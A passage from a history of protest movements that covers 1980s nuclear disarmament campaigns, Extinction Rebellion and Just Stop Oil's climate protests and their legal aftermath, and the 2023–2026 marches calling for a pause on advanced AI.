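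The protests did not stop the deployment. In 1983, voters in West Germany and Britain re-elected governments that supported the missiles, and Britain's Labour Party lost badly on a promise to remove them. Cruise missiles reached Greenham on 14 November. The West German parliament approved the Pershings eight days later, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe. The protesters had changed the public debate but had not won over parliamentary majorities, and few European countries held a referendum on the missiles.

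### Doctors and the nuclear winter

Physicians brought a different kind of expertise to both movements. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, left medicine to campaign and helped to revive Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group from the early 1960s. Its members gave talks on what a single large bomb would do to their audience's city. The bomb would destroy most of the hospitals, kill many of the doctors and leave more people with severe burns than all the country's specialist units could treat. This was a powerful reply to officials who said the country could recover from a nuclear war. But doctors were experts on the effects of nuclear war, not on how to prevent it, so supporters of deterrence could accept the medical claims without changing their position.

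In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Evgeni Chazov, who treated Kremlin leaders, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Like the Pugwash conferences, it could reach people close to the Soviet government. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Critics objected that Chazov had signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

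Researchers had long known that nuclear explosions start fires, but had given little thought to the smoke. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study of it in *Science*. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out quickly, and would absorb sunlight, leaving the ground dark and cold. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. They called this a nuclear winter. Attacks on cities with only 100 megatons could have a comparable effect. In the same issue, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

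The study implied that a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's country even if nobody fired back, and would also harm neutral countries far from the fighting. But the study came too late to explain the rise of the freeze movement. Sagan and his colleagues presented their results at a conference in Washington that opened on 31 October 1983, the day the Senate set the freeze proposal aside.

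Other scientists doubted the numbers. The study's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds and no oceans to supply warmth. The amount of smoke was also uncertain, since it depended on how much of each city would burn and how high the soot would rise. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a model with winds and oceans, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the average summer cooling would be closer to 10 or 15 degrees. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very unlikely, but even a much smaller drop could destroy a harvest. A large international review had concluded in 1985 that hunger might kill more people than the explosions. Later models have again found severe cooling that lasts for years, and researchers still disagree about the smoke.

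Some critics also accused Sagan of mixing science and politics. He had described the results in *Parade*, a popular magazine, before *Science* published them, and he used them to argue for very deep cuts in weapons. The Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible but argued that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Both sides already wanted to prevent a nuclear war, so the climate models could not settle their disagreement.

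### Who deserves credit for the missile treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s, the Pershings and the cruise missiles at Greenham. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's sites on a scale that Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963.

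Wittner and Cortright give protest much of the credit. There is good evidence that it changed what Reagan said. In his first year, his defence secretary had wanted forces that could "prevail" in a nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The files Maar studied show that officials were watching the movement closely that month and looking for ways to weaken it. David Gergen, the White House communications director, later recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as a "dagger" aimed at its defence programme. The memos in those files are better evidence than such recollections, because the officials who wrote them were not trying to explain themselves to historians.

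Protest also helped to open the talks. In a passage quoted by the History News Network, Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state wanted early negotiations partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in Europe. In November 1981, a month after the large march in Bonn, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s. Talks on long-range weapons began in June 1982. Jeffrey Knopf also credits the freeze movement with helping to bring Reagan's government into negotiations.

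But most observers thought that Reagan's early proposals were meant to produce a stalemate, according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites. The talks did reach a stalemate. If the movement had ended at that point, its main effect would have been to make the government sound more peaceful.

Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, argue that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might propose this to the Soviet leader "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". Wittner treats this as evidence of public pressure, and the condition Reagan attached does suggest that he was thinking about politics. But public opinion did not require him to propose abolishing every nuclear weapon, an idea that horrified his advisers. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*,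 a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". Reagan's convictions explain better than protest does how far he was prepared to go, though they do not explain why he waited until 1982 to reassure people.

Another explanation is that rearmament forced the Soviet Union to give way. According to ZNetwork, George Bush said that the Russians "couldn't keep up" and that listening to "all those nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. This explanation has some merit for the INF Treaty. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped the Pershings but left hundreds of Soviet missiles in place, and if the European protesters had prevented deployment, NATO would have had less to trade. But the Soviets first responded to deployment by leaving the talks. They made concessions only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, years after the military pressure began.

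Gorbachev's decisions are the most direct cause of the treaty. In February 1987 he stopped demanding limits on Reagan's missile defence plan as a condition of an agreement on missiles in Europe. That demand had helped wreck their summit at Reykjavik the previous autumn. He also agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States would. His predecessors had done neither, though they faced the same American weapons and much the same protests.

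Wittner replies that protest had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met leaders of Western peace groups, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. But he was talking to an American newspaper and wanted Western goodwill. He also had other good reasons to spend less on weapons, including a failing economy. Meyer suggests that the movement had a less direct influence, because its pressure led to a return to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform at home. This is plausible but depends on several uncertain steps.

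The dispute over nuclear tests also shows how little the movement could do without a willing president. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in the summer of 1985 and kept renewing the halt, which lasted 19 months. Reagan refused to join it, though freeze campaigners strongly supported it, and Solomon counts 25 American tests in that time. The treaty Reagan did sign resembled his own offer of 1981.

That offer was also close to the demand of European marchers, whose placards rejected the cruise missiles, the Pershings and the SS-20s. NATO's 1979 plan had assumed that at least some of the new missiles would stay, so the protests probably helped make complete removal an official aim. Cortright attended a meeting of the German Greens in 1987 and found them glum because they still saw the deployment as their defeat. He told them to claim the treaty as their own. They deserved some of the credit, but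 the protests explain the opening of the talks much better than they explain the agreement six years later.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

The INF Treaty lapsed in 2019, after President Trump withdrew from it. By then the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew out of IPPNW's Australian branch in 2007, had won a very different kind of treaty. Campaigners had spent decades trying to persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, but ICAN worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons to make the weapons illegal, as other campaigns had done with landmines and cluster bombs. It stressed what nuclear explosions do to people and gave survivors of the bombings and tests a prominent place.

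In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

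The treaty now has 75 full members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

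The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds only the countries that join it, so it has not required anyone to dismantle a warhead. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful, and eventually too politically damaging to keep. Opponents, whose case NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises, say it divides countries and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the main nuclear powers have joined. So far there is little sign that either has happened on a large scale. The older treaty is in difficulty, since its last three review conferences ended without agreement, but its members were already divided before the ban.

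The ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February, and more than 12,000 warheads remained. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke for IPPNW (2026). In their final declaration, the members rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other country to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima, made the same appeal. Her native Japan still has not signed the treaty.

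## Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, 2018–2026

In 2018 Extinction Rebellion (XR) revived the Committee of 100's 1961 plan to fill the jails until the British government gave way, this time to force action on climate change. Its founders were a small group of activists in Stroud, Gloucestershire, including Gail Bradbrook, a biophysicist by training, and Roger Hallam, an organic farmer who was researching civil disobedience at King's College London. On 31 October 2018 they gathered outside Parliament and declared "the bonds of the social contract to be null and void". In November their supporters blocked five bridges over the Thames.

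XR made three demands of the government, which it now calls Tell the Truth, Act Now and Decide Together. The first was to declare a climate and ecological emergency. The second was to halt biodiversity loss and cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025. The third was to be guided by a citizens' assembly, in which about 100 randomly chosen people would hear from experts and decide what to do.

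The third demand was partly a reply to critics who thought it undemocratic to break the law to pressure an elected government. XR answered that elections had failed to deal with the problem and that ordinary people, not XR, should choose the policies. But this could conflict with the second demand, since an assembly free to decide might not choose 2025 as the deadline.

Hallam thought marches and petitions had failed because governments could ignore them. He believed that if thousands of people blocked a capital city and invited arrest, the government would have to negotiate or jail large numbers of peaceful people, which would win the protesters sympathy. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) describes a disagreement among researchers and activists about how much public support such a plan needs. Some think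 unpopular protests can succeed by drawing attention to a problem and attracting recruits, while others think a movement most people dislike can't put enough pressure on a government.

### The 3.5% rule

XR's founders were confident partly because the political scientist Erica Chenoweth had found that no government withstood a challenge that involved at least 3.5% of the population at its peak. In Britain that would be about 2.3 million people.

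The rule came from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. According to the Commons Library, an online library for activists, all the campaigns sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede from a country. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its whole goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Turnout meant the number of people seen at the largest single event, not the total over the campaign.

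The 3.5% rule may not apply to climate policy in a democracy. Dictators often fall when officials and soldiers stop obeying them, and a huge crowd can persuade soldiers that the government is finished, but XR was not trying to win over the army. An elected government facing protests by 3.5% of the population also has to consider how the other 96.5% may vote at the next election. A dictator can fall in a day, but cutting emissions to zero takes decades of laws and spending, which later governments can reverse.

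Bringing 3.5% of a country onto the streets may also be a sign that a movement is winning rather than the reason it wins, since a movement that can do this usually has much wider support already. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth calls the figure a description of past campaigns and warns against chasing it without building a broader following. The original campaigns were not aiming for 3.5%, because the rule did not exist yet. Most of the successful nonviolent campaigns never reached that level, and the uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed after more than 6% of the population had taken part.

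Kyle Matthews, an XR member in New Zealand, argued in *Social movements and the misuse of research* (2020) that the group had misapplied this research and neglected more useful strategies as a result. XR could reply that disruption sometimes works in democracies too. The Gilets Jaunes had recently made the French government change several policies, though they were not consistently nonviolent. Their example supports disruption in general but not a threshold of 3.5%. XR never came near that threshold. If 50,000 people took part in its largest protests, they were less than 0.1% of the population.

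### April 2019 and the laws that followed

Extinction Rebellion (XR) blocked five road junctions in central London for most of ten days from 15 April 2019. Police made more than 1,000 arrests, and the organisers claimed tens of thousands of participants.

Political decisions came quickly afterwards. On 30 April the environment secretary, Michael Gove, met representatives of XR. The next day the House of Commons approved a Labour motion to declare an environment and climate emergency. In June Parliament changed the 2050 target in the Climate Change Act from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, and six parliamentary committees announced a citizens' assembly on how to reach it. Within ten weeks, XR appeared to have got some version of all three of its demands.

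The link is clearest for the emergency declaration. Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn opened the debate by crediting groups like XR with forcing politicians to listen. But the motion had no legal force, and the school strikes were also putting pressure on Parliament. Some councils had declared emergencies months earlier.

The process that led to the net-zero law began about two weeks before XR's launch. In mid-October 2018, the government asked its independent advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to tighten the emissions target. The request followed a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. On 2 May 2019, the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and thought an earlier date was not credible. Theresa May, who was about to leave office, also wanted a legacy. Protest may have made it easier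 for her to overrule the Treasury's worries about cost. But the estimate quoted at the start of this history, that protest added 40 to 70 percentage points to the chance of specific British emissions reductions in 2019, looks much too high if it covers this law.

Studies of protest's effect on what politicians say have produced different results. One study, described by the University of Oxford, used machine learning to sort the arguments in parliamentary debates. Arguments for climate action increased when protests took place, and so, to a lesser extent, did arguments for delay. The researchers concluded that protest had influenced the net-zero law, though debates are only indirect evidence of why a government makes a decision. *Does protest influence political speech?* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) compared local climate protests with about 2.4 million tweets by 553 MPs and about 150,000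 parliamentary speech records. A protest in an MP's area led the MP to say more about the climate online, but not in Parliament. Both findings could be true, because a national wave of protest might change what every MP talks about while a local protest leads to only a few more tweets.

Climate Assembly UK resembled XR's third demand more in form than in substance. Its 108 members, chosen to reflect the population, met over six weekends in early 2020, moving online during the pandemic. The parliamentary committees asked them how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, so they could not propose XR's date of 2025. In their report that September, they supported measures such as higher taxes on frequent flyers, but the government was free to ignore it. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was asked an equally narrow question in 1976, but the city council turned its answer into law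 within five weeks.

### Claims of extinction and the scientists' response

XR's name refers to the extinction of other species as well as humans, and its claims about other species were close to the scientific consensus. An intergovernmental assessment in May 2019 estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction, many within decades. XR drew criticism for its claims about human deaths. In August 2019 Hallam told the BBC that climate change would kill six billion people this century. When Andrew Neil questioned an XR spokeswoman, Zion Lights, about similar claims that October, she accepted that some scientists disputed them.

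Hallam's figure of six billion deaths over the remaining 80 years of the century would average 75 million a year, more than the number of people who now die annually from all causes. The World Health Organization had estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Hallam's average is 300 times as large, though the WHO estimate covers only heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, and leaves out wars and the collapse of states. The IPCC's assessments describe severe and widening harm, especially to the poor, but do not predict human extinction. They project that the policies in place at the end of 2020 would probably lead to about 3.2°C of warming by 2100.

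Worrying about extinction is easier to justify than predicting it. In 2022 a group led by Luke Kemp argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases, including warming well above 3°C and the way food shortages, conflict and disease might worsen one another. Toby Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about one in 1,000. On that estimate, climate change is a catastrophic risk with a small chance of being an existential one. XR could show that Britain should cut emissions faster without appealing to existential risk, but it needed something like an emergency to defend a deadline of 2025.

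Some scientists criticized the protesters' claims, while others supported the protests. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who had worked on the IPCC's 1.5°C report, warned protesters in April 2019 against saying that humanity had 12 years left. The report described how fast emissions must fall to limit warming and did not predict a disaster in 2030. Allen feared people would lose trust when 2030 passed. But 94 academics had publicly supported XR before its launch, and in October 2019 several hundred scientists signed a declaration endorsing nonviolent civil disobedience over the climate.

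Two doctoral students at the University of St Andrews founded Scientist Rebellion in 2020, whose members wore white lab coats when they broke the law in protest. In 2021 they leaked a draft of an IPCC report because they expected governments to weaken the final summary. In April 2022 they organised protests in more than 25 countries, and the NASA climate scientist Peter Kalmus chained himself to the door of a bank in Los Angeles. Supporters thought that people would take warnings more seriously if scientists acted as though they believed them. Scientists who took part risked their jobs and their reputation for impartiality. In January 2023 Oak Ridge National Laboratory dismissed the ecologist Rose Abramoff after she and Kalmus interrupted a scientific conference with a banner.

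Like the doctors who campaigned in the 1980s, these scientists were experts on the danger but no more qualified than anyone else to judge whether sitting in a road would work.

### What disruption did to public opinion

Researchers have studied that question more closely for these groups than for any earlier movement in this history. Kenward and Brick surveyed a nationally representative panel of 832 people before, during and after the April 2019 protests. The share who had heard of XR rose from 9% to 50%. Concern about the environment rose by 0.16 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the range past another 6% of the population. Support for disruptive protest did not change significantly on average, but opinions about it moved further apart.

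Kenward was a member of XR, which collected the data, though the two researchers registered most of their hypotheses and methods before analysing it. A bigger weakness is that only 442 people answered the last survey. Concern also rose as much among people who had not heard of XR as among those who had. The school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary on climate change were getting attention at the same time. In other polls, however, the share of people naming the environment among the country's top three problems rose from about 17% just before the protests to about 27% afterwards, and the timing is probably not a coincidence.

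To test whether the protests had changed public opinion, Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 people on the first two days of the protests. They showed some of them a BBC report, others a Daily Mail article or a video by XR, and the rest an unrelated clip about Shakespeare. XR's video produced a medium-to-large increase in support for disruption, the BBC report a small one and the Daily Mail article none. None of the three made people more concerned about the environment. The experiment therefore confirms that protest can change what people think of protesters, depending on who reports it, but not that the protests caused the rise in concern.

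Just Stop Oil, which began its protests in 2022, had a more provocative style and a narrower demand, that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its supporters blocked oil depots, threw soup over the glass in front of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and, for five days that November, climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab learned of the M25 plan in advance and arranged for YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the protests. Of these, 1,415 answered again afterwards. Ozden and Ostarek (2023) published the data as *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*.

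The researchers were looking for a radical flank effect on Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group that relies on lawful campaigning. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Their average support rose by 0.09 points for each point of awareness. Multiplying such estimates by the average rise in awareness shows how much of each change they can explain:

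| Average score | Before | After | Change | Change linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | +0.21 | – |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | +0.21 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even if the link is causal, it accounts for only about a third of the gains for Friends of the Earth. The rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which opened the day before the protests. Social Change Lab itself credited COP27 with most of the rise in support for climate policies. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest, is less careful. Its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites the later journal version of the study for a rise in support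 for Friends of the Earth from 50.4% to 53.7%, or about two million people. The review presents this rise as evidence of a radical flank effect, although most of it might have happened without the protests.

Experiments can separate a group's influence from that of other events happening at the same time. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, told about 1,650 people about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 points after the violent version and 69.3 after the peaceful one, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations.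 The first group's tactics changed support for the moderates, but making its aims more extreme, by having it demand an end to fossil fuels within a year, had no significant effect.

An earlier experiment on animal rights, with about 1,100 people, found an effect of the same size. In that experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made a positive result more likely, since people would normally hear about a roadblock and a letter from Friends of the Earth days or weeks apart.

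The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. It tested a representative sample of 8,001 people in France, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure or no protest. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. Extreme protest did not make people like a moderate group any better. A smaller study of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), also found that extreme tactics harmed the activists' image, but found no loss of support for climate action.

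In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt used real news articles because people do not usually encounter protest through a researcher's description. She chose 100 at random from British coverage, giving more weight to those more people would read. She and a colleague compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had not. The readers were more likely to name the environment as a top problem. About 3% more of them supported three climate policies, but about 5% fewer called themselves environmentalists. The results are preliminary, and nobody knows whether such effects add up over hundreds of articles or fade within the day.

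These studies all find that disruption makes the people who do it somewhat less popular. They differ on whether moderate groups benefit, and any benefit is small. There is little British evidence that disruption causes a large backlash against climate policy. For example, Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies in three surveys of about 2,000 people around the time of Just Stop Oil's blockades in April 2022. Given the French result, the same may not be true in other countries.

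Just Stop Oil was unpopular. DJS Research's *51% of Brits have an unfavourable opinion of the Just Stop Oil* (2023) reported that, after a protester interrupted the World Snooker Championship in April, 51% had an unfavourable opinion of the group and 16% a favourable one. By July the figures were 64% and 17%, according to YouGov's *Do you have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the campaign group* (2023). Choosing a more relevant target would not have helped much. In YouGov's *But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?*, 81% accepted a demonstration in a town square, but only 26% accepted disrupting a fossil fuel power station and 11% accepted blocking a motorway.

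Unpopular protesters may still get results. Insulate Britain, an offshoot of XR, blocked the M25 and other roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation, and later said it had failed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports Social Change Lab's view that the blockades put insulation on the political agenda, and that more moderate groups could then use the attention to win policy changes. But energy prices rose steeply in the same months, which would have made insulation a political issue even without the roadblocks.

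### New laws and longer sentences

Parliament responded to the roadblocks by giving the police more powers and allowing courts to impose heavier penalties. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 created a statutory offence of causing a public nuisance, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and made it possible to jail people for obstructing a highway. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or people in a way that could cause serious disruption. It also created offences of tunnelling and of interfering with major infrastructure, and let police search people without suspicion in designated areas.

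Some juries had been sympathetic. In 2021 a jury acquitted six XR protesters who had damaged Shell's London headquarters, although the judge had told jurors that five of the six had no defence in law. In November 2023 another jury acquitted nine women who had broken windows at the bank HSBC. The women relied on a rule that excuses damage if the defendant honestly believes that the owner would have consented had they known of the damage and its circumstances. They argued that the bank's owners would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis.

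The Court of Appeal ruled out most uses of this defence in March 2024. It held that the "circumstances" meant those of the damage itself, such as when and how it happened, and did not include the state of the climate or the defendant's reasons for protesting. Evidence about climate science was therefore irrelevant. In 2022 the same court had ruled that in cases of significant damage juries need not consider whether a conviction would disproportionately limit the right to protest. Judges also did not accept that protesters faced the kind of immediate danger that a necessity defence requires.

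Climate protesters were now in much the same position as the Wethersfield defendants of 1962, who could not call experts on nuclear war. The judges were reasonably concerned that a trial about a broken window could become a trial of government policy. But the rule left defendants with little to tell a jury except their motives, and some judges restricted that too. In 2023 a London judge jailed several people for contempt of court for telling juries about climate change after he had forbidden it.

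The heaviest sentences came in July 2024, after a jury convicted Hallam and four others of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. They had planned the M25 protest and recruited for it on a video call. The judge sentenced Hallam to five years and the others to four years each. The organisers of the Wethersfield protest had received 18 months at most, under the Official Secrets Act. In September, Phoebe Plummer received two years and Anna Holland 20 months for throwing soup at *Sunflowers*.

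Sixteen protesters appealed together, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence to four years and those of his four co-defendants to between two and a half and three. It shortened one other sentence and dismissed the remaining ten appeals, including Plummer's and Holland's. The court accepted that a conscientious motive could still reduce a sentence, but the terms it left in place were far longer than most peaceful protesters in Britain had faced in the twentieth century.

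Poll results on these punishments depend heavily on the question. In 2023 most people thought a fine or something milder was the best punishment for disruptive, nonviolent protest, according to the University of Bristol's *New survey reveals British public generally think disruptive, non-violent protesters should not be imprisoned*. Of the 2,069 adults surveyed, 68% disapproved of Just Stop Oil. But when YouGov asked about the actual sentences a year later, 65% thought the M25 terms were about right or too short, and 73% said the same of the *Sunflowers* terms. People may be more lenient towards protesters in general than towards someone they have seen throw soup at a painting. They may also assume a sentence is reasonable because a judge passed it. Either way, the jail terms did not bring the widespread public sympathy that Hallam's theory required.

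### The trials of 2026

Two recent cases show how much now depends on the jury. In September 2026 Daniel Knorr stood trial at Oxford for spraying orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, an eighteenth-century library building, three years earlier. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that the judge ruled out the consent defence and the proportionality argument. He indicated that he could suspend the sentences if Knorr and fellow protester Noah Crane pleaded guilty, but that a conviction at trial might mean prison. Crane changed his plea. Knorr's barrister withdrew because there was no legal defence left to argue, so Knorr spoke for himself.

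He told the jurors that another jury had acquitted protesters who did more damage at King's College London and had no better legal defence. Hallam was one of those protesters, and the same judge had presided over their trial. Knorr's jury convicted him after three hours. He received a suspended sentence of 20 weeks, and Crane received one of 16 weeks.

On 25 November 2026 a London jury acquitted five XR protesters of conspiracy to commit criminal damage at the headquarters of News UK, which publishes *The Sun* and *The Times*. During the heatwave of July 2022, protesters had broken windows there and glued up posters to accuse the company of misleading people about the climate. Alison Fleming, a teacher and one of the five, said in Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026) that there had been no evidence of a conspiracy and that she hoped the verdict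 meant it was getting harder to mislead people about the climate.

Juries do not give reasons. The jurors may have sympathised with the protest, or they may have doubted that the prosecution had proved an agreement to break windows. The case had also taken more than four years, and a wait that long can punish defendants even if they are acquitted. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025), the court postponed the trial for 17 months on the day it was due to start, because it had booked too many trials.

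### After the roadblocks

Both groups had given up mass disruption by then. XR had seen the limits of disruption in October 2019, when some members climbed onto a London underground train during the morning rush and angry commuters pulled them off. Many in the group had opposed the idea because the train was electric and its passengers were not causing the problem. On New Year's Day 2023 XR announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and prioritise attendance over arrests. That April tens of thousands of people joined a four-day gathering around Parliament, which XR had organised with many other environmental groups and with the police's knowledge. The government met none of XR's demands. XR continues as a network of local groups, and in October 2026 Extinction Rebellion UK published an appeal to "find common ground on water".

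Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it was "hanging up the hi vis", and held a last march in London the next month. It claimed victory because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. But Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had repeatedly condemned the group, and the International Energy Agency had concluded in 2021 that a world on course for net zero would need no new oil and gas fields. Without records of how Labour decided, it is hard to say whether the protests helped or whether the party adopted the policy in spite of them.

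The group still raises money through its website, and much of its news is now about court cases. After his sentencing, Crane, who was 18 at the time of the Oxford protest, said he would probably break the law again before his two-year suspended sentence ended.

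## The campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI, 2023–2026

At least one co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, Frieda Lurken, went on to campaign about AI. At the end of 2025 she helped to start Pull the Plug, a British group that wants the public to control how AI develops. The wider campaign was more than two years old by then, and most of it has kept strictly to the law.

Like the campaigns of 1945 and 1974, the campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI grew out of warnings by experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Unlike the biologists of 1974, most signatories could not stop the work themselves, and no major developer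 paused. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that contained no commitments but ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### From two protesters to a thousand

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) describes the group's first London protest, outside Google DeepMind's office, where Joseph Miller was the only person to join the organiser, Alistair Stewart. In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, supporters planned protests in seven cities in six countries. But by the spring of 2025, no PauseAI protest in Britain had attracted as many as 50 people.

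The first sizeable march took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug led it past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Participants then sat in small groups to discuss their fears, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) stressed that the placards were not against technology as such.

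A new group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco in March and July. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported on the first march, which the group had advertised online. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) described the second, which he had joined, as "goofy and polite", with a marching band.

Protests became more frequent that autumn. On 20 October a new American organisation, Irreplaceable, held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, including one in San Francisco covered by KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters during the company's stock market debut, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

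On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street. CiudadCCS in Caracas covered the march in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and Anadolu Agency in Turkey covered it in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched between the same two places with giant figures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Murden (2026) covered the second march for the Socialist Workers Party's newspaper in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

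| 2026 | Place | Estimates of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | 300 at its peak (Transformer); more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| 21 March | San Francisco | "Dozens" (Campbell); 189 on the event page (Stop The AI Race) |
| 11 July | San Francisco | "Low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| 20 October | San Francisco | About two dozen (KQED) |
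| November | San Francisco | More than 100 (International Business Times UK) |
| 21 November | London | Nearly 1,000 (CiudadCCS); around 1,000 (Mills); "hundreds" (Anadolu Agency) |
| 5 December | London | "Hundreds" (Murden; Mills) |

Most of the February figures are compatible, because Pull the Plug's figure of 500 includes people who came only to the discussion afterwards. The claim that thousands attended conflicts with the other figures, and no other account supports it. The March figure of 189 comes from an online registration list rather than a count of people in the street.

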